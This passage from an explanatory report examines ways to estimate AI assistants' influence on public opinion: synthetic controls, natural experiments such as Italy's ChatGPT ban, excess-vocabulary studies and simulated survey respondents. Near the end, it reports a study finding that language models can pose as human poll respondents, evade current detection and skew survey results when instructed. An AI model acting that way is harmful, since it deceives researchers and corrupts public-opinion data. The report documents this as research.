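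Even a small institution may not be able to withhold access. In *Guidance Over Adoption*, Gallegos (2026) tested a course-specific assistant on about 300 econometrics students in Chile, but university rules did not let him deny the control group access. He instead sent encouraging messages to a random third of the students, which raised reported use by 11 percentage points, and measured how far the information spread to the others.

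People could also get round a regional block with virtual private networks, which make a device appear to be somewhere else. If 30% of people in the blocked regions did this, both the direct effect and the spillover would shrink by 30%, and the estimate would drop from 5.2 to 3.6 points. An analyst could correct for this if the share were known, as with secret use in a holdout. Switching to a rival assistant would be a worse problem, because if everyone in the blocked regions switched to one with the same lean, the estimate would be zero. To prevent that, the block would have to cover every assistant, including the AI summaries in search engines, and only a government could require that.

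People would also know about a blackout that covered half a country, because it would be in the news for as long as it lasted, and those in the blocked regions might blame the government. If their resentment lowered support for the government's policy by 2 points, the estimate would rise from 5.2 to 7.2, and an experiment that ought to understate the effect would overstate it. On a different question, resentment could equally lower the estimate. Unlike the bias from leakage, this bias has no predictable sign, and the analyst could not separate it from the assistant's effect, because people in all the blocked regions would know they were blocked.

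Starting the block late shrinks the estimate further, as it does with a late holdout. If half of the influence of four years' use persisted after a block in 2026, the estimate would be 2.6 points instead of 5.2.

Encouragement avoids most of these difficulties because nobody loses anything. A campaign could promote assistants in 20 of 40 regions, but it needs non-users to persuade. In a country where half of the people already use assistants, a campaign as effective as the messages in Chile would raise use by 11 points, which would move regional opinion by about 0.6 points. Even with good pre-launch polls, a 40-region trial could reliably detect only shifts of at least 2.8 points.

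## Synthetic controls and natural experiments

Researchers are unlikely ever to cut off AI assistants for half a country, but assistant use sometimes differs between places for reasons outside their control. People in one country take up an assistant sooner than people in another, a company launches a feature late in some markets, or a government blocks a product. Social scientists call this a natural experiment. It costs far less than a randomized trial, but because places aren't assigned at random, those without the assistant may differ from those with it in ways that affect opinion.

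### Building a comparison country out of several

Even the most similar neighbour is rarely similar enough to the affected country to serve as its baseline. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010), in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, recommend a weighted average of several places. To study a tobacco control programme that California introduced in 1988, they weighted other American states so that the average closely followed California's cigarette sales before the programme. By 2000, annual sales in California were about 26 packs per person lower than in this synthetic California, and they took that gap as the programme's effect.

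The average is called a synthetic control, and the places available for it are the donor pool. For opinion, the baseline in a given year t would be:

estimated B(t) = w₁ × Y₁(t) + w₂ × Y₂(t) + … + wⱼ × Yⱼ(t)

The estimated baseline, estimated B(t), is a weighted average of the donor countries, w₁Y₁(t) + w₂Y₂(t) + …, where Y₁(t) is support for the policy in the first donor country in year t and w₁ is that country's weight. No weight may be negative, and the weights must add up to one. Abadie (2021) explains in *Using Synthetic Controls* that these two rules prevent extrapolation, since an average can't be higher than the highest donor or lower than the lowest. The analyst chooses the weights that minimize the squared gaps between the affected country and the average over the years before the launch. The full method can also match traits such as age and income. After the launch, the analyst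 keeps the weights fixed and estimates the effect as P(t) − estimated B(t), where P(t) is support in the affected country.

Suppose that the invented country has three possible donors, A, B and C, where nobody uses an assistant.

| Year | Invented country | A | B | C | 0.6 × A + 0.4 × B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 42% | 40% | 45% | 55% | 42% |
| 2020 | 43% | 42% | 44.5% | 52% | 43% |
| 2022 | 44% | 44% | 44% | 56% | 44% |
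| 2026 | 53% | 49% | 44% | 58% | 47% |

Weights of 0.6 on A, 0.4 on B and zero on C reproduce all three earlier polls exactly. The same weights give 47% in 2026, so the estimate is 6 points, which is correct. Using A alone would have given 4 points and B alone 9, although both countries had the same support as the invented country in 2022. A simple average of all three donors would have given 2.7. The event that raised support by a point everywhere also raised the donors' figures, so it cancels out.

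To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, the analyst runs a placebo test, repeating the calculation for each donor as if it were the one with the assistant. Since no donor had the assistant, these gaps show the method's own error. The size of a gap can mislead, though. C and its closest match, B, are 14 points apart in 2026, more than twice the gap in the invented country, but they were already about 10 points apart before 2022. Abadie and colleagues therefore compare ratios of the error after the event to the error before it. The ratio is only 1.4 for C but much larger for the invented country, which goes from an almost perfect match to a gap of 6 points.

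The p-value is the share of places, including the affected country, whose ratio is at least as large as the affected country's. With 19 donors, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 20, so an analyst with fewer than 19 can't reach the usual 5% threshold, however large the effect.

### Donors where people use assistants too

Abadie and colleagues assume that the treatment in one place does not affect outcomes in others. They also say that such comparisons require some places to be exposed and others not, or exposure to differ notably between places. In 2026 an analyst would struggle to find a usable donor country where nobody uses an assistant.

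If 30% of people in each donor country use the same assistant, their own use adds 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 points to average support, and exposure through others adds 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 points. The synthetic control then rises from 47% to 48.8%, and the estimate falls from 6 points to 4.2 points.

| Adoption in the donor countries | Synthetic control | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 6 points |
| 30% | 48.8% | 4.2 points |
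| 50% | 50% | 3 points |
| 80% | 51.8% | 1.2 points |

The match before 2022 is equally good in every row, so it can't reveal the problem. The estimate shrinks as assistants spread, even though their effect on the invented country stays the same.

An analyst who knows how many people use assistants in each place can try to correct for this by dividing the raw estimate by the difference in adoption. The invented country and donors at 30% differ by 70 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 4.2 / 0.7 = 6 points. This works only if opinion changes linearly with adoption, and in the same way everywhere. If journalists and politicians take up assistants before other people do, the first 30% of users could produce half of the total effect. The raw estimate would then be 3 points and the corrected one 4.3, instead of 6.

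The correction also magnifies every other error. If 50% of people in the affected country and 30% in the donor countries used assistants, the raw estimate would be 1.2 points. The analyst would have to divide this by 0.2, the difference in usage, so a 1-point error from any other source would become a 5-point error. Real comparisons between similar countries are likely to have a usage gap closer to this one than to the gap between 100% and 30%.

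Contamination usually makes the estimate too small, but it can also make it too large. If people in the donor countries use a rival assistant that would lower support by 2 points under universal use, then 30% adoption lowers the synthetic control to 46.4% and raises the estimate to 6.6 points. A donor country can also be contaminated without having any users. If its people get a tenth of their news and conversation from the affected country, their support rises by 0.4 points and the estimate falls to 5.6 points.

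### Early adopters, elections and sparse polls

Countries don't adopt assistants at random. Early adopters are probably richer and better educated, and their politics may already have been heading in a different direction. Synthetic controls correct for some of this by comparing a country with a weighted average of others. Abadie and colleagues model each place's outcome as the sum of a common trend, the effects of recorded traits, the effects of hidden traits and noise, and they let the influence of the hidden traits change over time. They show that if the weighted average closely matches a country's outcomes for many years before adoption, it probably resembles that country in its hidden traits too. The simpler difference-in-differences method assumes that the influence of hidden traits stays constant.

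But the earlier years can only reveal traits that mattered at the time. Suppose people in early-adopting countries trust technology more. Before 2022, this trust didn't affect support for the policy in the invented country. Then the government proposes to pay for the policy by automating hospital administration, which increases support among people who trust technology. Even a synthetic control that matched perfectly from 2018 to 2022 would lead researchers to attribute this extra support to the assistant.

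Wars and elections bias the estimate when they affect some countries more than others. If an election campaign raised support in the invented country by 2 points, and there was no election elsewhere, the estimate would rise to 8 points. If a war on country A's border raised support there by 3 points, the synthetic control would rise by 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 points and the estimate would fall to 4.2. The estimate would also be 4.2 if 30% of people in the donor countries used the assistant, so an analyst could not tell from the polls alone which had happened.

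Surveys also provide little data for the method. The proof that the bias is close to zero requires the number of earlier periods to be large compared with the size of temporary shocks. Many opinion questions appear in a survey once a year or less, and a poll of 1,000 people has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Support in the invented country moved by only 2 points between 2018 and 2022. If the 2018 poll had been 1.5 points too high, at 43.5%, the best weights would have been 0.36 on A and 0.64 on B, the synthetic control would stand at 45.8% in 2026, and the estimate would be 7.2 points. An ordinary sampling error in the 2018 poll would therefore have changed the estimate by more than a point.

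With 30 donor countries and five polls, some set of weights will often reproduce the past almost perfectly, whether or not those countries have anything in common with the affected one. Statisticians call this over-fitting, because the weights match the noise as well as the trend. *Synthetic Controls in Action* (Abadie and Vives-i-Bastida, 2022) makes preventing it a main theme. Abadie describes a partial safeguard, which is to divide the earlier years into two halves and use the second to check predictions made from the first, though with six annual polls each half would have only three.

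### A petition site that launched its tool late in Australia

The most useful natural experiments come from staggered launches, because people in the late countries have not yet had the product. In 2023 the petition website Change.org added a tool, built on an OpenAI model, that drafts a petition from a short description of the cause. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada had full access from the start of October, but Australians had to wait until late December. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) uses the eleven weeks in between. It subtracts the change in Australia from the change in the other three countries, a method called difference-in-differences. The method assumes that without the tool all four countries would have followed parallel paths, as they had before it arrived.

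Access to the tool lengthened the median petition by 54 words, from a baseline of 110, and made it harder to read by about one and a half American school grades. It also made petitions more alike, raising their average similarity by 0.056 from 0.24 on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers estimate that people used the tool for more than half of the petitions they wrote while they had access. The share of titles containing the word "implement" rose from under 1% to between 4% and 5%, with a jump in October in the three early countries and another around December in Australia. It is hard to explain this pattern without the tool.

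Petitions did no better at winning support. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −6.4 to +1.3, so the drop could be due to chance. The share that reached ten signatures was lower in the weeks after the launch than just before testing began. Yet independent raters judged the petitions from the AI period to be better written and more persuasive. Corpus and colleagues suggest that the drafts may lack substance, that readers may suspect AI, or that people may put less effort into promoting a petition they didn't write. A large change in what people read did not produce a similar change in how they responded, so a developer can't measure the slant of an assistant's answers as a substitute for measuring opinion.

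Petition writers in all four countries could also use ChatGPT or another outside tool. The study assumes that they did so to a similar extent everywhere, so outside use would cancel out. Before the launch, the researchers detected similar levels of AI writing in Australia and the other countries, which is some evidence for this assumption.

If countries with and without the built-in tool use other chatbots at similar rates, comparing them measures the effect of the tool but not the effect of AI as a whole. Suppose that AI adds 100 words to every petition it drafts, that 20% of people everywhere already use a chatbot, and that the new tool raises the share using any AI to 60% in the countries that have it. Petitions in those countries would average 40 words longer than petitions elsewhere, but 60 words longer than they would be without any AI. An opinion study that compared countries with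 and without one company's product would have the same problem, and in 2026 far more than 20% of people would already be using other assistants.

As a check, the researchers also built a synthetic control from Australia, India and New Zealand, although the last two had not followed parallel paths. The results pointed the same way. With only three donors, a placebo test across countries could never produce a p-value below 0.25. For their main analysis, they ran a placebo test with a pretend launch date in October 2022 and found no significant effects.

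### Sixty-six launches that never happened

A comparison can pass at one pretend date and fail at others. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) try many more dates in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*. They examine whether people stopped seeking advice from strangers on Reddit once they could ask a chatbot. Earlier studies of Reddit and the programming site Stack Overflow had found anything from a 25% fall in activity to no fall.

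One study compared 26 communities that offer practical information, on subjects such as tax and car repair, with 90 hobby communities, where people mostly post projects and photographs that a chatbot can't replace. It counted posts in the six months after ChatGPT's launch and in the same months a year earlier, to control for seasonal swings. Posts in the information communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities. The rise was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval rules out a fall of more than 3.4%.

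The researchers also looked at six communities where people ask questions out of curiosity, such as r/explainlikeimfive. Posts there fell by 18.3% relative to the hobby communities (p = 0.002), but this isn't strong evidence that ChatGPT had taken over such questions, because the communities had been shrinking at about that rate for years. When the researchers repeated the calculation at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, they found a fall at every date, averaging about 18%.

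A p-value of 0.002 means that random differences between communities would rarely produce so large a gap if the two groups had been moving in parallel. The placebo dates test whether they were moving in parallel, which the p-value does not. The true effect at each placebo date is zero, so any effect the regression estimates there must come from something else.

Subtracting the usual drift works only when the drift is steady. Communities that offer emotional support gained about 11% a year relative to hobby communities at the placebo dates, and lost about 2% after ChatGPT's launch. Subtraction would suggest that ChatGPT caused a fall of roughly 11%. But the placebo results for these communities ranged from a 17% loss to a 27% gain, so a 2% loss was not unusual. Ibrahim and Zaki tried to correct the comparison between support and information communities for drift, but the results were still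 either biased or too noisy to use.

Studies of opinion need this test at least as much, because political opinion in different countries, regions and age groups drifts apart all the time. If support for a policy were growing half a point a year faster in early-adopting countries than in late ones, a 2-point gap would open in four years even without assistants. The polls' sampling error would not account for that gap, and larger samples would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong estimate. Suppose the gap between the invented country and its synthetic control had ranged from −2 to +2 points in earlier four-year periods. An estimate of 4.2 would be well outside that range, but the estimate of 1.2 that the analyst would get with donors at 80% adoption would be within it.

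To run the test over four-year periods, an analyst needs a long history. Annual polls from 2000 to 2022 contain 19 such periods, but only five that don't overlap. The Reddit study's longer comparison, of 2021–22 with 2024–25, had the same problem. Posts in the information communities rose by 24% relative to the hobby communities, but the data allowed only one placebo date. Google had also made a licensing deal with Reddit in the meantime and introduced AI summaries in its search results, so the researchers decline to attribute the rise to ChatGPT. Opinion takes years to move, so studying it requires long comparisons, which have these same problems. Even a long, stable history can't rule out the effect of something else new that happened at the same time as the launch.

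### Words as donors

A synthetic control can use words as donors instead of places, as in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024). ChatGPT's early versions used certain words unusually often, above all "delve". The researchers tested whether people had begun to say these words in unscripted conversation, where they could not paste in an AI's text. They transcribed 737,083 hours of podcasts and measured the share of episodes each month that contained a given word.

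Researchers identified the words ChatGPT prefers by having it edit texts that people had written before its release and comparing how often each word appeared before and after editing. For each preferred word, they built a synthetic control from 100 candidate words whose use had followed a similar path over the previous six years. They used only donor words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, and excluded the 20 words closest in meaning to the preferred word. Someone who starts to say "delve" may say "explore" less often, which would contaminate the comparison.

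Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, the use of "delve" was about 44% above its synthetic control in science and technology podcasts, 32% above in education podcasts and 31% above in business podcasts, with no increase in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more common relative to their controls. Placebo tests that treated each of 28 earlier dates as the launch showed no change in the trend of these words at those dates.

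A separate experiment supports the idea that chatbots cause such changes. The 496 participants played a picture game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After a three-minute distraction, they described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word in 58% of cases and the alternative in 23%, and only 15 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

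The effect of AI assistants is much easier to measure in vocabulary than in opinion. There are thousands of words, most of which ChatGPT uses at ordinary rates, and old recordings show how often people used them each month. Nobody can go back and poll people in 2019 on a question that no one asked. A war might change how often people say "missile", but probably not how often they say "meticulous". And for the first 18 months, most chatbot users used the same model, so its word choices left a distinctive mark.

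An analyst could copy the design with survey questions by measuring the assistant's lean on each one and using those where it has none as donors for those where it has one. In the invented country, the synthetic control for support for the policy would then combine opinions about, say, the voting age and Sunday shopping. But opinions are more closely tied together than words are. Someone who comes to support the policy may also think better of the government that proposed it, and then of its other plans. Removing every related question, as the researchers removed synonyms, might leave very few donors.

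Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT may influence all language to some extent, so even their neutral words may be affected. They argue that the difference between favoured and neutral words still reflects ChatGPT's preferences. That difference is enough to show that an influence exists, but a penalty must be based on the full size of the influence. If the assistant had raised support for the policy by 6 points and support on the donor questions by 1 point, because it makes people more agreeable to new proposals, the estimate would be 5 points instead of 6.

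The influence on "delve" also did not last. After mid-2024, the word fell below its synthetic control, by 15% in science and technology podcasts and by 35% in a sample of all podcast types. By then people had learned to recognise it as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. Other words, such as "boast" and "showcase", kept their gains. If opinions behave similarly, an estimate of an assistant's influence depends heavily on the year it is made, and public discussion of the influence may reverse it.

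### Italy without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023 over privacy concerns, and access returned about four weeks later. The ban is attractive as a natural experiment because it was sudden and Italian users had not chosen it. Researchers have used it mainly to study programmers, who leave a public record of their work on the code-sharing site GitHub. *Beyond Code* (2025), for example, compares the weekly activity of Italian users with that of users in France and Portugal before, during and after the ban.

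The first results on Italy's ChatGPT ban came within weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. Among Italians who belonged to an organisation, the chance of releasing a new version of a program fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced this paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which covered over 36,000 users, used broader measures of output and reached quite a different conclusion. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days without ChatGPT, perhaps because they no longer had to find and fix its mistakes. Experienced ones were slightly less productive on routine tasks. The findings changed this much even though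 GitHub records activity to the second, so an analyst with a poll every few months should not expect to learn much from a ban.

The ban was also easy to get round. In the 2023 paper, the researchers used a version of the synthetic control method, with other European Union countries as donors, to estimate what Italians would have searched for without the ban. On the ban's first working day, Google's index of searches for virtual private networks was 52 percentage points higher in Italy than in the synthetic Italy. Use of a hard-to-block version of Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, rose by about 9% over the week. Synthetic controls suit this question well because Italy's ban gave people in France or Austria no reason to hide their location. Italians could also turn to other AI tools, since GitHub's coding assistant and the chatbots Claude and Bard stayed available.

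Italy's ban was far too short to show the assistant's effect on opinion. In the invented country, a one-month ban that only prevented a month's growth in the assistant's effect would leave support an eighth of a point lower than otherwise. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 1.25 million respondents in the banned country, even with a perfect estimate of what support would have been without the ban. If earlier influence also halved every year, as in the example of the late holdout, the difference would be about a third of a point, and 170,000 respondents would be enough. The true total effect is 6 points in either case. Italy's ban also came only four months after ChatGPT's release, so there can't have been much influence to remove.

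A longer ban would still have the weakness of a late holdout, because people who lose an assistant may keep the opinions it gave them. As with a regional blackout, news of the ban could itself change people's views, in this case on privacy or the government.

Technical outages avoid the politics but are shorter still. If opinion shifts by an eighth of a point a month, a day without the assistant would prevent about 0.004 points of change. A worldwide outage also leaves no unaffected countries to serve as donors. Outages might show what people use instead of the assistant, such as a search engine or a rival, and an analyst could use that to work out what a holdout group would do.

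Permanent blocks on AI assistants last long enough to study. ChatGPT has been unavailable in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, among other countries. But the governments that block it also tend to restrict the press, and people there may be unwilling to tell pollsters their real opinions. China has popular assistants of its own, so its people still have access to AI. No weighted average of these countries would have tracked opinion in a democracy before 2022, and even if some weights happened to fit, there would be little reason to trust them for later years.

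Researchers could learn more by randomly giving people in such a country access. Kreitmeir and Raschky describe an experiment by Chen and Yang (2019), who gave randomly chosen internet users in China a way around the country's censorship. Access alone did not lead people to seek out uncensored news, but access combined with encouragement to read it did, and it changed their political knowledge and beliefs. The same experiment with an assistant would measure the direct effect on people who had never used one, though it would still miss the spillover.

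## Forecasting present opinion from data gathered before assistants

Comparisons with people or places that lack an assistant get worse as assistants spread, but data from before assistants were widely used don't have this problem. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so widely used assistants cannot have affected a 2019 survey or text written that year. A pre-adoption forecast uses only such data to predict present opinion, and the prediction serves as the baseline.

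In principle, the gap between this forecast and today's polls reflects the full effect of assistants, including the spillover that holdouts miss and regional trials capture only in part. But it also reflects everything else that has affected opinion since 2022.

### Extending a trend

In the invented country, support for the policy was 42% in 2018, 43% in 2020 and 44% in 2022. A straight line through these polls reaches 46% in 2026. Pollsters find 53% that year, so the estimated effect is 7 points instead of the true 6. The extra point comes from events unrelated to AI that did not affect the earlier polls. The estimate is still closer than the 9 points given by the starting-state baseline, which holds opinion at 44%.

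The estimate of 7 can be wrong because the analyst drew the wrong trend, because events moved opinion after 2022, or because AI has contaminated the data gathered since then. More data can reduce only part of the trend error, the part that comes from sampling. Suppose there was one poll a year and each had a standard error of s. The standard error of the line in year t is then:

s × √(1/n + (t − m)²/S)

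Here n is the number of polls, m is their average year, and S is the sum of the squared distances between each poll's year and m. Five polls of 1,000 people from 2018 to 2022 give s = 1.58 points, m = 2020 and S = 10. For 2026 the standard error is 1.58 × √(0.2 + 3.6), or about 3.1 points, and the 95% interval extends twice that far on either side of the forecast.

The table compares this with a longer series of polls. The last column assumes that the analyst knows the trend exactly, but that unforeseeable events cause a lasting random shift in support each year, typically of 1 point.

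| Forecast for | Sampling error, 5 annual polls | Sampling error, 23 annual polls | Unforeseen events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | ±3.3 points | ±1.3 points | ±2.0 points |
| 2024 | ±4.2 | ±1.4 | ±2.8 |
| 2026 | ±6.0 | ±1.6 | ±3.9 |
| 2030 | ±9.9 | ±2.0 | ±5.5 |

With five polls, the interval around the estimate of 7 runs from about 0 to 14, including sampling error in the 2026 poll. Using polls going back to 2000 greatly reduces the sampling error but does not improve the figures in the last column.

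With a longer history, forecasters must also choose which trend to extend. Suppose that support was 41% in both 2010 and 2014, before the rise to 42% and 44%. A straight line through all four polls predicts 44.5% in 2026, a line through the last two predicts 46%, and a curve that fits all four exactly predicts 47%. The estimated effect is therefore 8.5, 7 or 6 points. The curve gives the right answer only by luck, since it assumes an accelerating rise and takes no account of the events that actually added the extra point.

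Events can make a forecast badly wrong. The Bank of England regularly asks British households how much prices have risen over the past year. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (Anesti, Hill and Joseph, 2025) reports that official inflation averaged 2.6% from 1989 to September 2021. In February 2023, people put inflation over the past year at 8.6% on average, close to the official 9.2%. A trend fitted to the earlier answers seems unlikely to have predicted such a rise in 17 months. ChatGPT had come out three months before that survey, so an analyst who trusted the trend might have attributed to ChatGPT several percentage points of perceived inflation that were due to food and energy prices.

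### Excess words in scientific abstracts

Extrapolation works much better for vocabulary. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, borrowed their method from studies of excess deaths in the Covid-19 pandemic, which compared actual deaths with the number that earlier years would predict. They took 15.1 million English-language abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contained a given word. They then projected the shares for 2024:

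expected share in 2024 = share in 2022 + 2 × (share in 2022 − share in 2021)

For words in decline, the baseline is the 2022 share, which keeps the estimates cautious. The baseline excludes 2023 because chatbots might already have affected that year's data.

"Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts in 2024 as projected, and the share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than projected. The number of words that passed the threshold for excess use was 454, compared with 190 in 2021, when journals were publishing heavily on the pandemic. Nearly all the excess words in the pandemic years described subject matter, such as "remdesivir", while nearly all those in 2024 were style words.

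Kobak and colleagues estimated how many authors had used a chatbot by counting abstracts that contained at least one word from a set of these style words. The share of abstracts containing any of 291 rare words was 13.6 percentage points higher than expected, and the share containing any of ten common words was 13.4 points higher. They conclude that chatbots had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts. This is a lower bound because a chatbot can process an abstract without adding any of the listed words.

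The method suits this question because the change was large and sudden and the data are plentiful. With a million abstracts a year, the projection for a word found in one abstract in 20 has a standard error of about 0.08 points. For polls of 1,000 people, the same formula gives a standard error of 5.7 points, which is larger than the 3 points by which the assistant in the invented country has moved support by 2024.

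The researchers also ran the calculation for each earlier year, much like the placebo dates in studies of natural experiments. Between 2013 and 2019, no word exceeded its projection by more than 1 point. Opinion on a single policy can easily move that much in a year for ordinary reasons. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) applies a similar method to engineering abstracts, with a trend from 2000 to 2022. It argues that a different trend model would not change its main finding because the jump is so large and affects so many words. In the invented country, the choice of trend moved the estimate by 2.5 points.

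*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026), a newer study by some of the same researchers, tightens the lower bound. It fitted a line to word use from 2018 to 2022 in 1.2 million full papers. In December 2025, half of the abstracts contained the word "these", against an expected 33%. The excess is 17 points, but a chatbot can only add the word to the 67% of abstracts that would otherwise lack it. Even if every abstract written with a chatbot's help contained "these", at least 17/67, or 25%, of abstracts must have been written that way. With the best sets of words, the estimate rises to 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers.

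That estimate depends on a three-year extrapolation, which Holzwarth and colleagues say becomes "more tenuous" with distance from ChatGPT's release. Some people may pick up words that chatbots use unusually often, as Yakura and colleagues found in podcasts, while others avoid them. Both teams think such changes are smaller and slower than the effect of direct editing.

The copying inflates an estimate of how many authors use chatbots, but an estimate of AI's whole effect on scientific prose ought to include it, just as the total effect on opinion includes spillover.

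### Simulated respondents

Extrapolating a trend requires a question that pollsters asked repeatedly before 2022, and many of today's questions are newer. For those, researchers might use a language model. They give the model a short description of a person, such as age, sex, region and party, and have it answer a survey question as that person might. If the model's training text ends before assistants spread, thousands of simulated respondents could stand in for a population that never had assistants.

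Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) made the early case for this approach in *Out of One, Many*. They wrote a first-person backstory for each participant in a large American election survey and had GPT-3, a model from OpenAI, complete a sentence about how that person voted. GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so the 2020 election tested it on an event that text could not cover.

| Vote for the Republican candidate | Survey participants | Simulated respondents |
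|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% |
| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% |
| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% |

Argyle and colleagues describe the differences as relatively small, and stress that the simulated and real votes agreed for 89% of individuals in 2020. But for a baseline, the change over time matters most. Between 2016 and 2020, the Republican share fell by 6.5 points among the participants but rose by 4 among their simulated counterparts. The 2020 error of 6 points is as large as the assistant's total effect in the invented country.

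The backstories included each person's party and ideology, which makes the individual-level agreement less impressive. Agreement was 97% among strong partisans but 53% among pure independents in 2020, barely better than chance. Assistants may have changed people's party and ideology by 2026, so the backstories for a baseline would have to come from surveys taken before 2022.

Later work has found that simulated answers vary too little. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a case in which a model gave the same answer in all 200 repeated calls, although it correctly described the split as 70 to 30 when asked for the whole distribution. This lack of variation can make an average badly wrong. If true support is 49% in one half of a population and 45% in the other, a model that always gives each group's majority answer produces an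 estimate of 0% instead of 47%. In that paper's tests, asking for the distribution directly cut the distance from the human results by more than half.

Small technical choices also affect simulated opinion. Anesti and colleagues shuffled the answer options for each simulated person because the order of the options affects models' answers. They also found that changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, moved average perceived inflation from 10.8% to 9.4%. An analyst can tune the temperature to match a past survey, but there is no survey of a 2026 without assistants to match. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) reviews earlier simulations and describes good matches for whole populations alongside systematic biases.

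Larger models may fix some of this. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) tested 85 small models built to the same design and 35 larger ones with up to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Most simulations of opinion surveys improved steadily with model size, though more slowly for groups that write little of the English-language web. Progress was also slow on the task closest to a pre-adoption forecast, predicting a person's answers in the 2019 wave of an American survey from their answers in earlier waves going back to 1986.

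### Events after the training data end

A model whose training text ends in 2021 has no information about later events, but it might still predict how people would react to them. For *In Silico Sociology*, Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans (2024) had GPT-3 answer questions about masks, vaccines and lockdowns as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. The model's training text ended before the pandemic, yet its answers reproduced the observed differences between the parties in 84% of cases. One could have expected the opposite pattern, because some psychological research links conservatism with fear of contamination, and Republicans had been more worried than Democrats about Ebola in 2014.

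Kozlowski and colleagues call such a model a "cultural time capsule". They argue that if its answers match later surveys, the public's reaction was already implicit in earlier debate, and if they don't, something new may have changed opinion. A developer looking for the effect of an assistant can't tell from a mismatch whether the cause was the assistant or something else, such as a war. The 84% figure also concerns which party was more in favour, whereas a penalty requires knowing the level of support to within a point or two.

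The inflation study tested the effect of adding later news to the prompt. Anesti and colleagues used a version of GPT-3.5 whose training data ended in September 2021 to simulate each real respondent's answers to the Bank of England's February 2023 survey. Without any news, the average simulated answer for current inflation was about 3%. When the prompt included recent price rises for food, energy and other goods, the average rose to between 9.4% and 10.8%, closer to the 8.6% among real people. However, the correlation between each real person's answer and the simulated one was close to zero. The simulated answers also had inflation falling too slowly, with a prediction of about 5.4% for five years ahead, while real people expected 3.9%.

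This suggests that a model can take in news it never saw in training. In the invented country, a simulated population might start at 46% and move to 47% once the analyst describes the unrelated events. But the analyst's description can carry some of the assistants' influence. Price statistics are safe enough, because an assistant's slant can't change prices. Most political events, however, reach people as articles and arguments, and by 2026 AI has helped to write some of those. If the news the analyst supplies carries a quarter of the spillover, the baseline rises to 48% and the estimated effect falls to 5 points. If the simulated people read and hear everything that real people do, they are in the position of a lone non-user among users, so the baseline is 51% and the estimated effect is 2 points, the same as from a holdout.

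Assistant use may have caused some of the events, such as changes in party programmes. The analyst has to include in the description only those that would have happened anyway, which requires already knowing much of the counterfactual.

Later knowledge can also enter a model without anyone supplying it. Anesti and colleagues gave several of OpenAI's models the same survey without price news. Average perceived inflation rose by about 3 points for each year later that a model was released, even among models with the same stated cut-off of September 2021. They suspect that information from after the cut-off entered during the later stage of training, in which developers adjust a model using people's feedback. Those people may use assistants, so a forecast of opinion could reflect the assistant influence that the old data were meant to exclude. Telling a current model to answer as if it were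 2022 won't solve this. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) notes that models cannot reliably judge which parts of their knowledge are too recent.

The cleaner solution is to train models only on text from before a fixed date, including in the later stages of training, as *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) proposes. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several existing model families, including ChronoGPT, with one model for each year from 1999 to 2024, and TiMaGPT, with cut-offs from 2011 to 2022. The TiMaGPT models are only as large as the smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and Ziems and colleagues' results suggest that small models simulate opinion poorly. It is also hard to keep later text out of old sources. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) mentions a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that still produced the phrase "Digitized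 by Google".

### Polls that AI answers

Even a perfect forecast would need a reliable 2026 poll to compare it with. Many polls now run online, where nobody sees the respondent. A study by Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, found that language models can imitate human respondents, escape current detection methods and, with simple instructions, push a survey's results in a chosen direction (Euronews, 2025).

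How often chatbots answer online surveys is in dispute. In a study described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), the survey company Prolific flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not human. It flagged 16% of 400 responses from a 13th source, Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The researchers attributed most of the flagged responses to older scripted bots because the answers were poor, while the chatbots they tested outdid humans on nearly every measure. Westwood replied that Prolific has a financial stake in the outcome, and that outsiders can't check the result because the company has not shared its detection tool.

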